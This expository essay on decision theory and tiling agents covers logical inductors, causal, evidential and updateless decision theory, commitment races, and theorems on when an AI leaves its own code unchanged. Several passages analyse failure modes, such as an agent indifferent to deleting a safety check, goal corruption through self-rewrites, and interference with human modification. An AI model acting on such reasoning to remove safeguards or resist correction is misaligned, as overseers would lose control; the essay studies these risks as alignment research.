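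The proof adds one choice at a time. The agent gains nothing by letting *B* make a single choice, because it already takes the action it values more. If *B* makes the first of two choices, the agent will then value its own next choice at least as highly as *B*'s. The agent's current expectations match what it expects its later ones to be, so it now values two choices by *B* no more than one by *B* followed by one of its own. That combination is worth no more to it than two choices of its own. The same reasoning extends to *k* choices.

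The further assumption is that the agent values "whatever I choose" as highly as the better of the two specific actions, even after *B* has made some of the recent choices. This is hard to guarantee because an agent learns little about actions it never takes. It is especially hard for rewrites of its own code, since the agent has no experience of the consequences of a kind of rewrite it has never made. The assumption also fails in some environments. For example, if the environment simulates the agent to predict its action, then punishes that action and rewards the other, "whatever I choose" is worth 0, while the agent may value each specific action at one half.

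Eisenstat's argument also leaves out most of the difficulty with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Because utility is a formula, the agent can calculate it for any sequence of choices. But such a formula cannot properly represent a world in which someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction. The obvious alternative is ordinary conditional probability, which divides by the probability of the sequence. If each of 20 choices has a probability of one half, their sequence has a probability of about one in a million. An error of one in a million before the division then changes the estimated utility by about 1, the whole range if utilities run from 0 to 1.

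A more serious limit is that the agent must be able to work out *B*'s choices in advance. The proof fails if *B* responds to its surroundings or uses the inductor's future prices. This requirement conflicts with the Vingean principle.

Errors can also accumulate. The discrepancy at each step shrinks to zero, and so does the sum over *k* steps if *k* is fixed, but the sum may not if *k* grows with time. Suppose the discrepancy per step on turn *n* is 1/*n*. Over ten steps the total is 10/*n*, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows, but over *n* steps it is always 1. An agent could therefore be confident that a long plan would succeed if it kept going, and still not start because it doubts that it would keep going. Parametric polymorphism does not have this problem, because each agent's proof of safety for κ steps is exact.

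### Whether to give up on proof

Abram Demski says he has lost interest in tiling approaches that try to fix the Löbian obstacle. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that their solutions look much less suspicious. He also thinks an agent is better described as maximising expected value than as proving that each action is safe. In his view, researchers should prove that a whole system has certain safety properties and that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions, then check what happens when the assumptions are only approximately true. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results of this kind for updateless agents. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, where he hopes the related Payor's lemma can replace Löb's theorem.

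His description of agents is more realistic, since any agent in the physical world has to act on uncertain beliefs. But the guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the limit, and an agent can benefit from them only if it survives its early rewrites. In the same discussion, Demski himself rejected arguments about what a learning system converges to, because interesting systems would take too long to converge.

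There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take any theorem and any margin of error and name a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is known to be impossible. One would search for a proof of the sentence while watching for a price that is still too low after the named day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem never approaches a dollar.

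"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. An agent could therefore misjudge every rewrite for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion. A market would suffer only a finite loss from such mistakes and could learn from them, but an agent's first mistake might replace its goal, and later versions would then use their more accurate judgments to pursue the wrong goal.

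Even a risk that shrinks steadily to zero is not enough. Suppose the *n*th rewrite has an independent chance of 1/(*n* + 1) of damaging the goal. By the millionth rewrite the risk is about one in a million, but the chance that all of them succeed is

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34\times\cdots\times\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}001}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}001}.$$

The logical induction criterion puts no limit on this accumulated risk.

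## Decision theories an agent would not want to replace

A decision theory is the rule an agent uses to turn its goal and beliefs into a choice. An agent with a fixed goal and accurate beliefs may still have a reason to rewrite this rule. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it does not prefer to switch to another. For the registers, it hardly matters which decision theory the agent uses, because the outcome depends only on what the agent writes. It starts to matter when someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction, the case that Eisenstat's argument could not handle. An AI could easily be in this position, since anyone with a copy of its code can run it and see what it does.

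### Causal and evidential decision theory

The two standard theories both weight the utility of each outcome by a probability, but they use different probabilities. An agent that uses evidential decision theory (EDT) asks how likely an outcome *o* is, given that it takes action *a*. An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) asks how likely *o* would be if something set its action to *a* and changed nothing except what *a* causes:

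$$V_{\text{EDT}}(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o),\qquad V_{\text{CDT}}(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,U(o).$$

A low barometer reading is evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the "do" operation on a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The operation cuts the arrows that lead into the action, sets the action to *a*, and follows the arrows that lead out.

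The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds a million dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
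|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential agent values the opaque box alone at 990,000 dollars and both boxes at 11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. A causal agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the box. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The causal agent therefore takes both and usually leaves with 1,000 dollars. Many philosophers think taking both is correct. Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends CDT, calls it "clearly the right answer".

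### Why a causal agent rewrites itself

Now suppose the causal agent hears about the game a day before the predictor reads the agent's code. The code is then one of the causes of the prediction. If the agent leaves its code alone, it expects to take both boxes and get 11,000 dollars. If it rewrites itself to take one box, it expects 990,000, so it would pay up to 979,000 for the rewrite. Even if the predictor is only 51 per cent accurate, a policy of taking one box is worth 510,000, while a policy of taking both is worth 491,000.

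Soares and Fallenstein worked out that a self-modifying agent using causal decision theory would, at time *t*, install a rule to choose from then on whatever is best according to its causal model at time *t*. In two otherwise identical versions of Newcomb's problem, the patched agent would take one box if the predictor reads its code after *t*, but both boxes if the predictor copied its code before *t*. It takes both in the second case because nothing it does from *t* onwards can have caused the prediction.

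This gap leaves the patched agent open to what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. In their example, a researcher who can predict programs perfectly has obtained the agent's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent 150 million dollars each unless the agent pays 100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent gets a chance to bind itself to refuse. If it is an agent that would do so, the researcher will see this in the original code and won't release the virus.

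But a causal agent treats the researcher's copy as a separate program that it can't influence. If the copy would not bind itself, the virus will come anyway, and an agent that has bound itself will lose 150 million instead of 100 million. An agent that is sure the copy would not bind itself would therefore pay almost 50 million to avoid the modification that would have protected it.

Evidential agents have a different weakness. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an agent that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict what the agent will do, asks it for 100 million dollars only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the request arrives, paying would be good news, because it would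 mean that there is no scandal. The evidential agent therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

An agent that pays loses 100 million in the 99.6 per cent of cases without a scandal and 150 million in the other 0.4 per cent, an average of 100.2 million. An agent that refuses loses 0.6 million on average. An evidential agent that knew about the scheme beforehand would therefore rewrite itself too, so that it would refuse.

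### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) is a problem for both theories at once. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails it works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and if so gives it 100. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12\times(-10)+\tfrac12\times 100=45.$$

Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it 10 dollars. Causal and evidential agents both update on what they see, so both refuse. Before the toss, either would pay up to 45 dollars for a way to bind itself to pay on heads.

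Soares and Fallenstein generalize from such cases that an agent that chooses a policy in advance never does worse, by its own prior, than one that chooses after updating, because it can always choose the policy "do whatever looks best once I have seen the evidence". The updating agent can't always imitate the best policy. However, choosing policies is only half the remedy. A causal agent that chose policies would refuse ordinary blackmail but still pay in the retro version, because it would treat the researcher's copy of its code as outside its control.

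### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) proposed a theory that addresses both halves. He imagined the decision from the point of view of an AI's code, which takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is another program that may run this code in several places, so the choice of output determines what happens in all of them. In his version of the mugging, one branch of the world program runs the agent on the input "heads", and the other runs Omega's prediction of what the agent does on "heads". A single output leads to the loss in one branch and the larger gain in the other.

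In updateless decision theory (UDT), *o* is an observation and $\pi^*(o)$ is the agent's response to it. Version 1.0 chooses each response separately:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big].$$

The expectation uses the agent's prior, not updated on anything the agent has observed. $\pi^*$ appears on both sides of the formula because the agent is reasoning about its own program, whose code it can obtain.

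An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, and the agent has to state the probability that the next ball drawn will be red. After one red ball has been drawn, its best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates. The answer it gives after seeing one red ball affects only the games that begin with a red ball, so the other games don't change which answer is best.

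Dai soon found that choosing responses one at a time can go wrong. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to press a red or a green button twice. Someone erases its memory of the first press and tells it that it is now making the second. It knows it gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is red with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) dollars for green and 5*p* for red. Red has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is above two thirds, so an agent with such a prior can press red twice and get 5 dollars instead of 10.

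Version 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \pi^*=\pi\big].$$

Version 1.1 compares the policies of pressing green both times, worth 10 dollars, pressing red both times, worth 5, and the two mixed policies, worth nothing, so it presses green. Version 1.0 would also have pressed green if nobody had told the agent which press it was on, because both presses would then have been responses to the same observation. The drawback of version 1.1 is the number of policies it has to evaluate. With two actions and 20 possible observations, version 1.0 must calculate 40 values, while version 1.1 must calculate more than a million.

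Both versions rely on a function that Dai left unspecified. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) calls it a "mathematical intuition". It gives the probability of each possible history of the world if the agent were to return a certain output or, in version 1.1, follow a certain policy. Dai called the handling of such mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

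Dai was responding to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), which starts from the observation that a choice can be the output of a computation that also runs elsewhere. Two calculators that work out 2 × 6 both show 12, though neither affects the other. Likewise, two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma make the same choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A causal agent reasons that if its copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. It therefore defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1. A timeless agent reasons that its copy will make the same choice it does, so it cooperates and gets 2. But a timeless agent still updates on its observations, so it refuses to pay Omega after heads.

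Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the idea of choosing a computation's output but doesn't update in this way. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an FDT agent considers which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. They call the link between separate processes that carry out the same function "subjunctive dependence". Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, which makes it very close to UDT 1.1.

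| Theory | Newcomb's problem, after the prediction | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
| Patched causal | Takes one if the patch came before the prediction | Pays if the patch came before the toss and the prediction |
| Evidential | Takes one box | Refuses |
| Timeless | Takes one box | Refuses |
| Functional, updateless | Takes one box | Pays |

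### Whether stability is a test of rationality

Demski and colleagues, following Yudkowsky, regard a decision theory that leads an agent to replace it as in some sense inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein explain the inconsistency. A causal agent has the same preferences before and after the predictor reads its code, and it tries to satisfy them at both times, but beforehand the agent would pay to prevent the choice it would make afterwards. The conflict must come from how it evaluates actions, because nothing else has changed.

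Some philosophers deal with the conflict through "sophisticated choice". A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and adopts only plans that it will carry out, so it doesn't plan to pay Omega. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Dai replied that this agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could do so before learning how the coin fell. Making consistent plans is therefore not enough for reflective stability. Philosophers call a theory with this stronger property "self-recommending", meaning that it counts itself among the theories an agent may choose.

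The critics accept that a causal agent would want to rewrite itself, but deny that this counts against CDT. MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of every option's outcome must choose the best one. In his example, someone must choose between two boxes. They can see a bomb in the left-hand box and will burn to death if they take it. The right-hand box is safe but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right-hand box.

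Under FDT, the person should take the box with the bomb. People with that policy almost never find a bomb in the box and almost always save 100 dollars, so the policy is better unless death is at least as bad as losing 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. MacAskill finds this absurd, since the person can see that this is one of the rare cases with a bomb.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection about blackmail. If a man's refusal would expose both his secret and the blackmailer, paying is better for him once the threat has arrived. A reputation for never paying may be useful, but that only shows that the disposition is useful, and a person can be better off with an irrational disposition. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses the principle at stake, which is that a plan is rational to choose exactly when each of its steps is rational to carry out.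 Reflective stability is convincing as a test of rationality only to someone who accepts a principle like this.

It is easy to support the critics by imagining a world that punishes some other theory. A critical essay, *Functional Decision Theory*, gives the example of a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT. Believers would have an excellent reason to change their minds, but this would not show that FDT is false. A defender answered that anyone can invent such a world for any theory, which is why people call these problems unfair. The fairness assumption excludes them by requiring that outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on how it computes its choice. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor responds only to how many boxes the agent will take. A causal agent can still object that the million dollars depends on a prediction about it, not on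 the act itself.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes this debate as an impasse and proposes treating payment to Omega as cooperation with one's past self instead of as a claim about rational choice. The recommended actions stay the same. This may be the most useful view for an AI's designers, because they don't have to settle what "rational" means. Both sides predict that a causal agent with access to its own code will not stay a causal agent, so a guarantee that assumes it will is worthless.

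Stability alone is a weak reason to choose a decision theory. The patched causal agent has no further reason to change, because it keeps judging everything from time *t*, but it still gives in to retro blackmail. A designer who wants an agent to resist has to choose a suitable theory at the start and can't count on the agent to adopt one later.

### A prior that evidence cannot correct

An updateless agent's policy is only as good as its prior. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), an agent initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will end up in Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy of updating. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth, even after it knows that it is on Earth.

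Imaginary lizards could also reward a worse choice. Suppose the register agent's prior gives Lizard World a 5 per cent chance, and the lizards give 20,000 to any agent that would write 3 and 5 on Earth. Writing that pair instead of 2 and 6 loses the agent 1,020 on Earth, or 969 after weighting by 95 per cent, while the lizards' reward is worth 1,000 after weighting by 5 per cent. An agent using UDT therefore writes 3 and 5. An updating agent that had established it was on Earth would write 2 and 6. The prior may include other worlds that reward the opposite, but nothing ensures that these rewards cancel out.

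Demski replies to people who say that UDT "solves" counterfactual mugging that an agent must first learn that it faces one, and learning requires a broad prior that includes many strange possibilities. He also asks how long an agent should keep paying for a single coin toss. Suppose Omega returns every week to ask for 100 dollars because of the same toss, and would have paid 10,000 dollars a week had the coin landed the other way. The bet is as favourable in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying.

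The conflict with learning is most serious for an AI that has to learn what people value. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives an example with two equally likely hypotheses, that people value rainbows or that they value puppies. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI will know which hypothesis is true within seconds of starting. The middle column of the table applies if each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true. The last column applies if people value rainbows or puppies just as much in the world that might have been.

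| Policy | Values concern this world only | Values extend to the other world |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever they do not value | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, an updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning beyond doubt that people value puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours" and thinks that real human values may include some. One commenter thought rainbows are the right answer, because if people care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which one they are in. Demski replied that this is true if the 50–50 split describes what people want. But if it describes their uncertainty about a definite set of values, Demski said, they risk a catastrophe they could have avoided.

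His remedy is to let the hypotheses bargain. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of an agent that updates normally, and $H_i$ the hypotheses. The AI chooses the policy that maximises

$$\prod_i\Big(\mathbb{E}[U\mid H_i,\pi]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid H_i,\pi_0]\Big),$$

with no hypothesis worse off than under $\pi_0$. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of 90, so the AI can't choose it. The bargain is still the best policy under some prior, though not the one the AI started with. The method breaks down if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain for one is then a loss for the other and the product can never rise above zero. Demski expects this to be common with the broad sets of hypotheses that machine learning uses.

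*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author, addresses a different problem, which is that an agent may commit itself before it has thought of some important possibility. Their proposal lets the agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of something new, and then reconsider its commitments using the revised prior. The obvious objection to any such compromise is that an agent that expects to revise its prior has a reason to prevent the revision, which brings back the instability that UDT was meant to remove. Demski answers that the agent has this reason only if it trusts its present prior. Designers who can't write down their own prior exactly would want their AI to work out which prior is right and act on what it finds.

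### Asking what a program would do if it did something else

UDT and FDT both require an account of what would happen if the agent's program gave an output that it does not actually give. Since the program is deterministic, this resembles asking what would follow if 2 × 6 were 13. Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to answer such questions with proofs. The agent looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that some policy leads to the best outcome. If it finds none, it tries the second-best outcome, and so on, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

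Suppose we use this method to evaluate a fixed program that always outputs "low", in a world where "high" scores 3, "medium" scores 2 and "low" scores 1. We can prove in arithmetic that the program never outputs "medium". Since a false condition implies anything, we can also prove that if the program outputs "medium", it scores 3. The method can therefore pick "medium" as the best policy. This can't happen when the program running the search evaluates itself, because a proof that the program never outputs "medium" could lead it to output "medium", and we would then have proved a false statement in arithmetic. But the search needs unlimited time, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to extend the method to probabilities.

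It is also unclear which other programs' outputs should change along with the agent's. An exact copy's should, but the other program might be written in a different language, match the agent only 80 per cent of the time, or belong to someone who guesses the agent's behaviour from a rough model. MacAskill considers FDT deeply indeterminate. Schwarz worries about how exactly to state CDT, so its definition is not settled either.

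### Commitment races

An agent that predicts well can lose to one that doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein recount a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human who has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

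The agent could avoid this by deciding in advance to write 9 whatever it predicts, but its opponent may do the same. Suppose two agents can each get 5 by splitting evenly, and each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will give way to a firm commitment. Committing to 9 then has an expected value of 5.4, so both commit, and both get nothing. In a commitment race, each side has a reason to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that agents who all want to avoid conflict may still insist on different ways of avoiding it.

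Yudkowsky objected to Soto that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn something and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said it is hard to decide how the agent's actions should depend on what it learns. If they depend on an opponent's behaviour, the opponent may exploit this, but if they don't, the agent may be stuck with a bad commitment. The agent has to decide this from its prior, before it has learned much, and agents with different priors may make incompatible decisions.

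Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto doubts it, because a cleverer agent also faces cleverer opponents, just as a better Go player finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself. Neither has a proof. Soto still thinks most deliberation will probably be safe, more because of particular agents' habits and values than because of their decision theory.

One compromise from the same discussion is an agent that is updateless about observations but updates on the results of calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, which should limit the races. But Omega can offer it the same bet using a distant digit of π instead of a coin, before the agent has calculated the digit. The agent would then want to bind itself to pay before doing the calculation, perhaps by building another agent that will pay, so the compromise is not reflectively stable.

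## Theorems on when updateless agents leave themselves unchanged

Updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the action an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance, so an agent that uses it should have no reason to bind or rewrite itself. That was much of UDT's appeal, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof before their *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), whose theorems they describe as mathematical sketches.

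In these theorems, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent's properties tile when its earlier versions trust its later ones. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, so each theorem depends on which modifications the agent can make.

### What a modified policy really does

Suppose the register agent faces two situations. During "set-up" it can wait, patch its own code, or pretend to patch it. At "start" it can write 2 and 6, write 3 and 5, or leave the registers alone. The patch forces it to write 2 and 6 at "start". Pretending looks exactly like patching to an outside observer but leaves the code unchanged.

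Every self-modifying action *a* has a double of this kind, written *â*, and a fixed list of responses that it forces. To find out what a policy really does, replace each self-modifying action with its double, put in the responses it would have forced, and repeat until no self-modifying action is left. The result is the effective policy, eff(π). For example,

$$\mathrm{eff}(\text{patch},\ \text{write 3 and 5})=(\text{pretend},\ \text{write 2 and 6}).$$

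All three policies that begin with the patch have this effective policy, because the patch overrides whatever the agent would otherwise have done at "start". A policy without self-modification is its own effective policy.

The procedure has to end in a single result, so patches can't keep undoing one another. Every patch must also be certain to work and force the same responses whatever the old code was.

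### Choosing the whole policy at once

The theorem for UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies, needs one assumption. Policy fairness requires two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility:

$$\mathrm{eff}(\pi_1)=\mathrm{eff}(\pi_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid \pi^*=\pi_1]=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \pi^*=\pi_2].$$

Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification (Theorem 1). For any such policy π, the effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). By policy fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected utility, so the agent can do just as well without modifying itself.

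The proof is valid but shows little about trust, because the agent fixes all its responses in one calculation and no earlier version ever has to rely on a later one. This setup fails the Vingean principle, which requires an agent to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. It is also unrealistic, because a capable agent has to do new work when it meets a new situation. Demski, in *Seeking Collaborators*, rejects an older approach for the same reason. That approach used "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that let a program look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, and trusting another agent is easy if you can foresee everything it will do.

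### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses each response separately and may be uncertain about the others. But it can get a worse outcome than necessary in problems like the one with the red and green buttons. An agent that expects its other press to be red presses red too, and gets $5 instead of the $10 for pressing green twice. Such an agent would have a good reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

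Theorem 2 excludes such traps with an assumption called policy coordination. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's responses, considered separately, to be at least as good as its own response. The button agent violates this because pressing green twice is the better policy, but the agent values a single green press less than a red one.

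Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action in some situation. Policy fairness implies that its effective policy is as good as its actual one. Policy coordination then implies that the agent must judge the effective policy's response in that situation to be at least as good as the self-modifying action. That response involves no self-modification, so the strict preference is impossible.

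The result depends almost entirely on policy coordination. Applied to the effective policy, policy coordination directly implies that the agent expects no gain from a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues call the assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good "bold and unjustifiable". They wanted a theorem in which the agent reaches that belief by reasoning about how it decides.

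### Theorem 3, step by step

Theorem 3 allows only simple modifications. Each self-modifying action must force exactly one response, in a different situation, and that response can't be another self-modification. The patch meets these conditions. Suppose patching and pretending each waste time worth 1 point, so the agent values its unmodified options as follows.

| At "set-up" | Writes 2 and 6 at "start" | Leaves the registers alone | Writes 3 and 5 |
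|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 20 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Pretends | 19 | −1 | −1,001 |

Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the expected utility of responding to "set-up" with *a* and to "start" with *b*, and let *V*(*a*) be the expected utility when the agent specifies only *a*. The set *N* contains the responses to "set-up" that don't modify the agent. The self-modifying action $a_m$ forces the response $\bar b$, and its double is $\hat a$.

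The proof also uses two descriptions of the response to "start". *J* is "whichever response belongs to the best pair", and *R* is "whichever response my decision rule picks". The agent may not know which response either description refers to. Demski and colleagues put special quotation marks around responses that the agent names outright, to distinguish them from descriptions. This turns the Vingean principle into a formal test, which a proof passes if the agent's trust rests on a description of its later choice rather than on a named choice.

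$$\begin{aligned}
V(a_m)&=V(\hat a,\bar b) &&\text{fine-grained fairness}\\
&\le \max_{a\in N}V(a,\bar b) &&\hat a\text{ is in }N\\
&\le \max_{b}\,\max_{a\in N}V(a,b) &&\text{definition of a maximum}\\
&\le \max_{a\in N}V(a,J) &&\text{faith in joint argmax}\\
&=\max_{a\in N}V(a,R) &&\text{action coordination}\\
&=\max_{a\in N}V(a) &&\text{knowledge of decision procedure}
\end{aligned}$$

Under fine-grained fairness, patching is worth 19, the same as pretending to patch and then writing 2 and 6 anyway. Pretending is one of the responses in *N*, so the best response in *N* is worth at least 19. In this case the best response is waiting, which is worth 20 if the agent later writes 2 and 6. Allowing other responses at "start" can't lower the maximum, and here it stays at 20.

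The next step replaces the named response with a description. Faith in joint argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value) requires the agent to expect at least 20 if it waits and later gives *J*, whichever response is in the best pair. Under action coordination, the agent is certain that *R*, the response its rule picks on its own, is the same as *J*, so *R* can replace *J*. The agent also knows that it will follow its rule, so the condition "and at 'start' I do what my rule picks" adds no information and can be dropped. Waiting is therefore worth at least 20 and patching 19, so the agent doesn't patch itself.

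Action coordination still excludes the button trap, but it is weaker than the condition in an earlier version of the theorem. If the button agent thinks its other press is equally likely to be red or green, it values green at $5 and red at $2.50. It presses green, which is part of the best pair, so action coordination holds. The earlier version also required that learning one response never change which other response is best. The button agent fails this requirement because it would switch to red if it learned that its other press was red.

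### The value of an unknown choice

Theorem 3 only narrowly passes the Vingean test. An agent can have faith in joint argmax without knowing what it will choose at "start", but it must know or overestimate how much that choice will be worth. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Eisenstat's argument about logical inductors needed a similar assumption.

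The register agent shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose the agent is sure that writing 2 and 6 would score 20, but has not finished working out which response its own rule will pick. It gives a 1 per cent chance to 3 and 5. Waiting is then worth

$$0.99\times 20-0.01\times 1000=9.8,$$

while the patch is still worth 19, because it removes the uncertainty. The agent now strictly prefers to modify itself. This happens even though its rule may in fact be about to pick 2 and 6, and the agent is certain that it will follow the rule.

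An overconfident agent has the opposite problem. If it expects 25 from whatever it will choose, it meets the assumption and leaves itself unchanged, even if its later choice turns out to be terrible. These theorems use only the agent's own expectations, so they can show that an agent trusts itself without showing that this trust is justified.

Theorem 3 also requires an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations, which are hard to define without contradiction. The self-describing probability function of Christiano and his co-authors could supply these expectations, but no program can compute it. Demski and colleagues concede that a theorem based on it would still be somewhat unrealistic.

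### What an agent with no reason to change might still do

All three theorems rule out a strict preference for self-modification, but not indifference. If patching cost nothing, it would be worth 20, the same as waiting, and the agent might do either. The agent's estimate that the choice makes no difference may be wrong. For example, an agent that is certain a safety check will never be needed could be indifferent to deleting it. A designer could break ties in favour of the existing code, or apply a small penalty to every modification. The penalty violates the fairness assumptions, but it only makes modification less attractive, so the conclusions still hold.

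The limit of one forced response is unrealistic for real AI systems, since retraining a neural network alters its responses to almost every input at once. The formalism also leaves out any change that depends on the old code, such as "do what I do now, but faster". Demski and colleagues expect to relax the limit but not to remove it for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences in finite time.

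Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class with guaranteed effects. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), the agent now assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This suits physical machines better, since a machine can modify itself by writing to the wrong memory address.

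The fairness assumptions exclude some ordinary situations as well as contrived ones, such as worlds that punish agents for being written in C++. Suppose a customer awards 5 extra points to agents whose code comes with a checked proof. An agent that could earn these points by rewriting itself in a form that is easier to verify, without changing its behaviour, would strictly prefer to do so. The theorems don't apply to this case, though the preference isn't a fault in the agent. *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) builds a similar restriction into its definition of a decision problem, which may run an agent's decision procedure on imagined situations but may not read its source code.

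The theorems hold for any utility function and any prior. An agent whose programmer typed a target of 15 instead of 12 has no more reason to change itself than one with the right target. The same is true of an agent that writes 3 and 5 to please imaginary lizards. The three theorems cover only modifications that the agent makes to itself, but Demski and colleagues hope that later ones will cover an AI that doesn't interfere when people try to modify it.

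### Acting now and binding oneself earlier

Fine-grained fairness also assumes that forcing a later action is equivalent to taking that action when the time comes. A critic of Demski's work on UDT argued that the two choices may be correlated with different facts about the world, and that UDT is therefore probably not stable.

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives the argument. Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build a program that never pays, or an updateless agent that follows EDT with Alice's prior. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build either kind. She expects the two updateless agents to make the same choice if they meet, but doesn't think her own choice of successor is evidence about anything on Bob's side.

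Once built, Alice's updateless agent would pay. It reasons that if it pays, Bob's updateless agent almost certainly pays too, so paying is worth −1 + ½ × 10 = 4 dollars and refusing is worth nothing. Alice agrees that Bob's updateless agent will probably pay, but she thinks her choice doesn't affect whether it does. She expects 5 dollars if she builds the program that never pays and 4 if she builds the updateless agent, so she builds the program.

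Alice follows ordinary EDT, but the critic thought the same problem would affect an updateless agent. Such an agent's decision to bind itself and its later decision to act are separate events, so other agents' choices may be correlated with only one of them. Under fine-grained fairness, building the program that never pays would be worth nothing to Alice, the same as refusing later, but she values it at 5 dollars.

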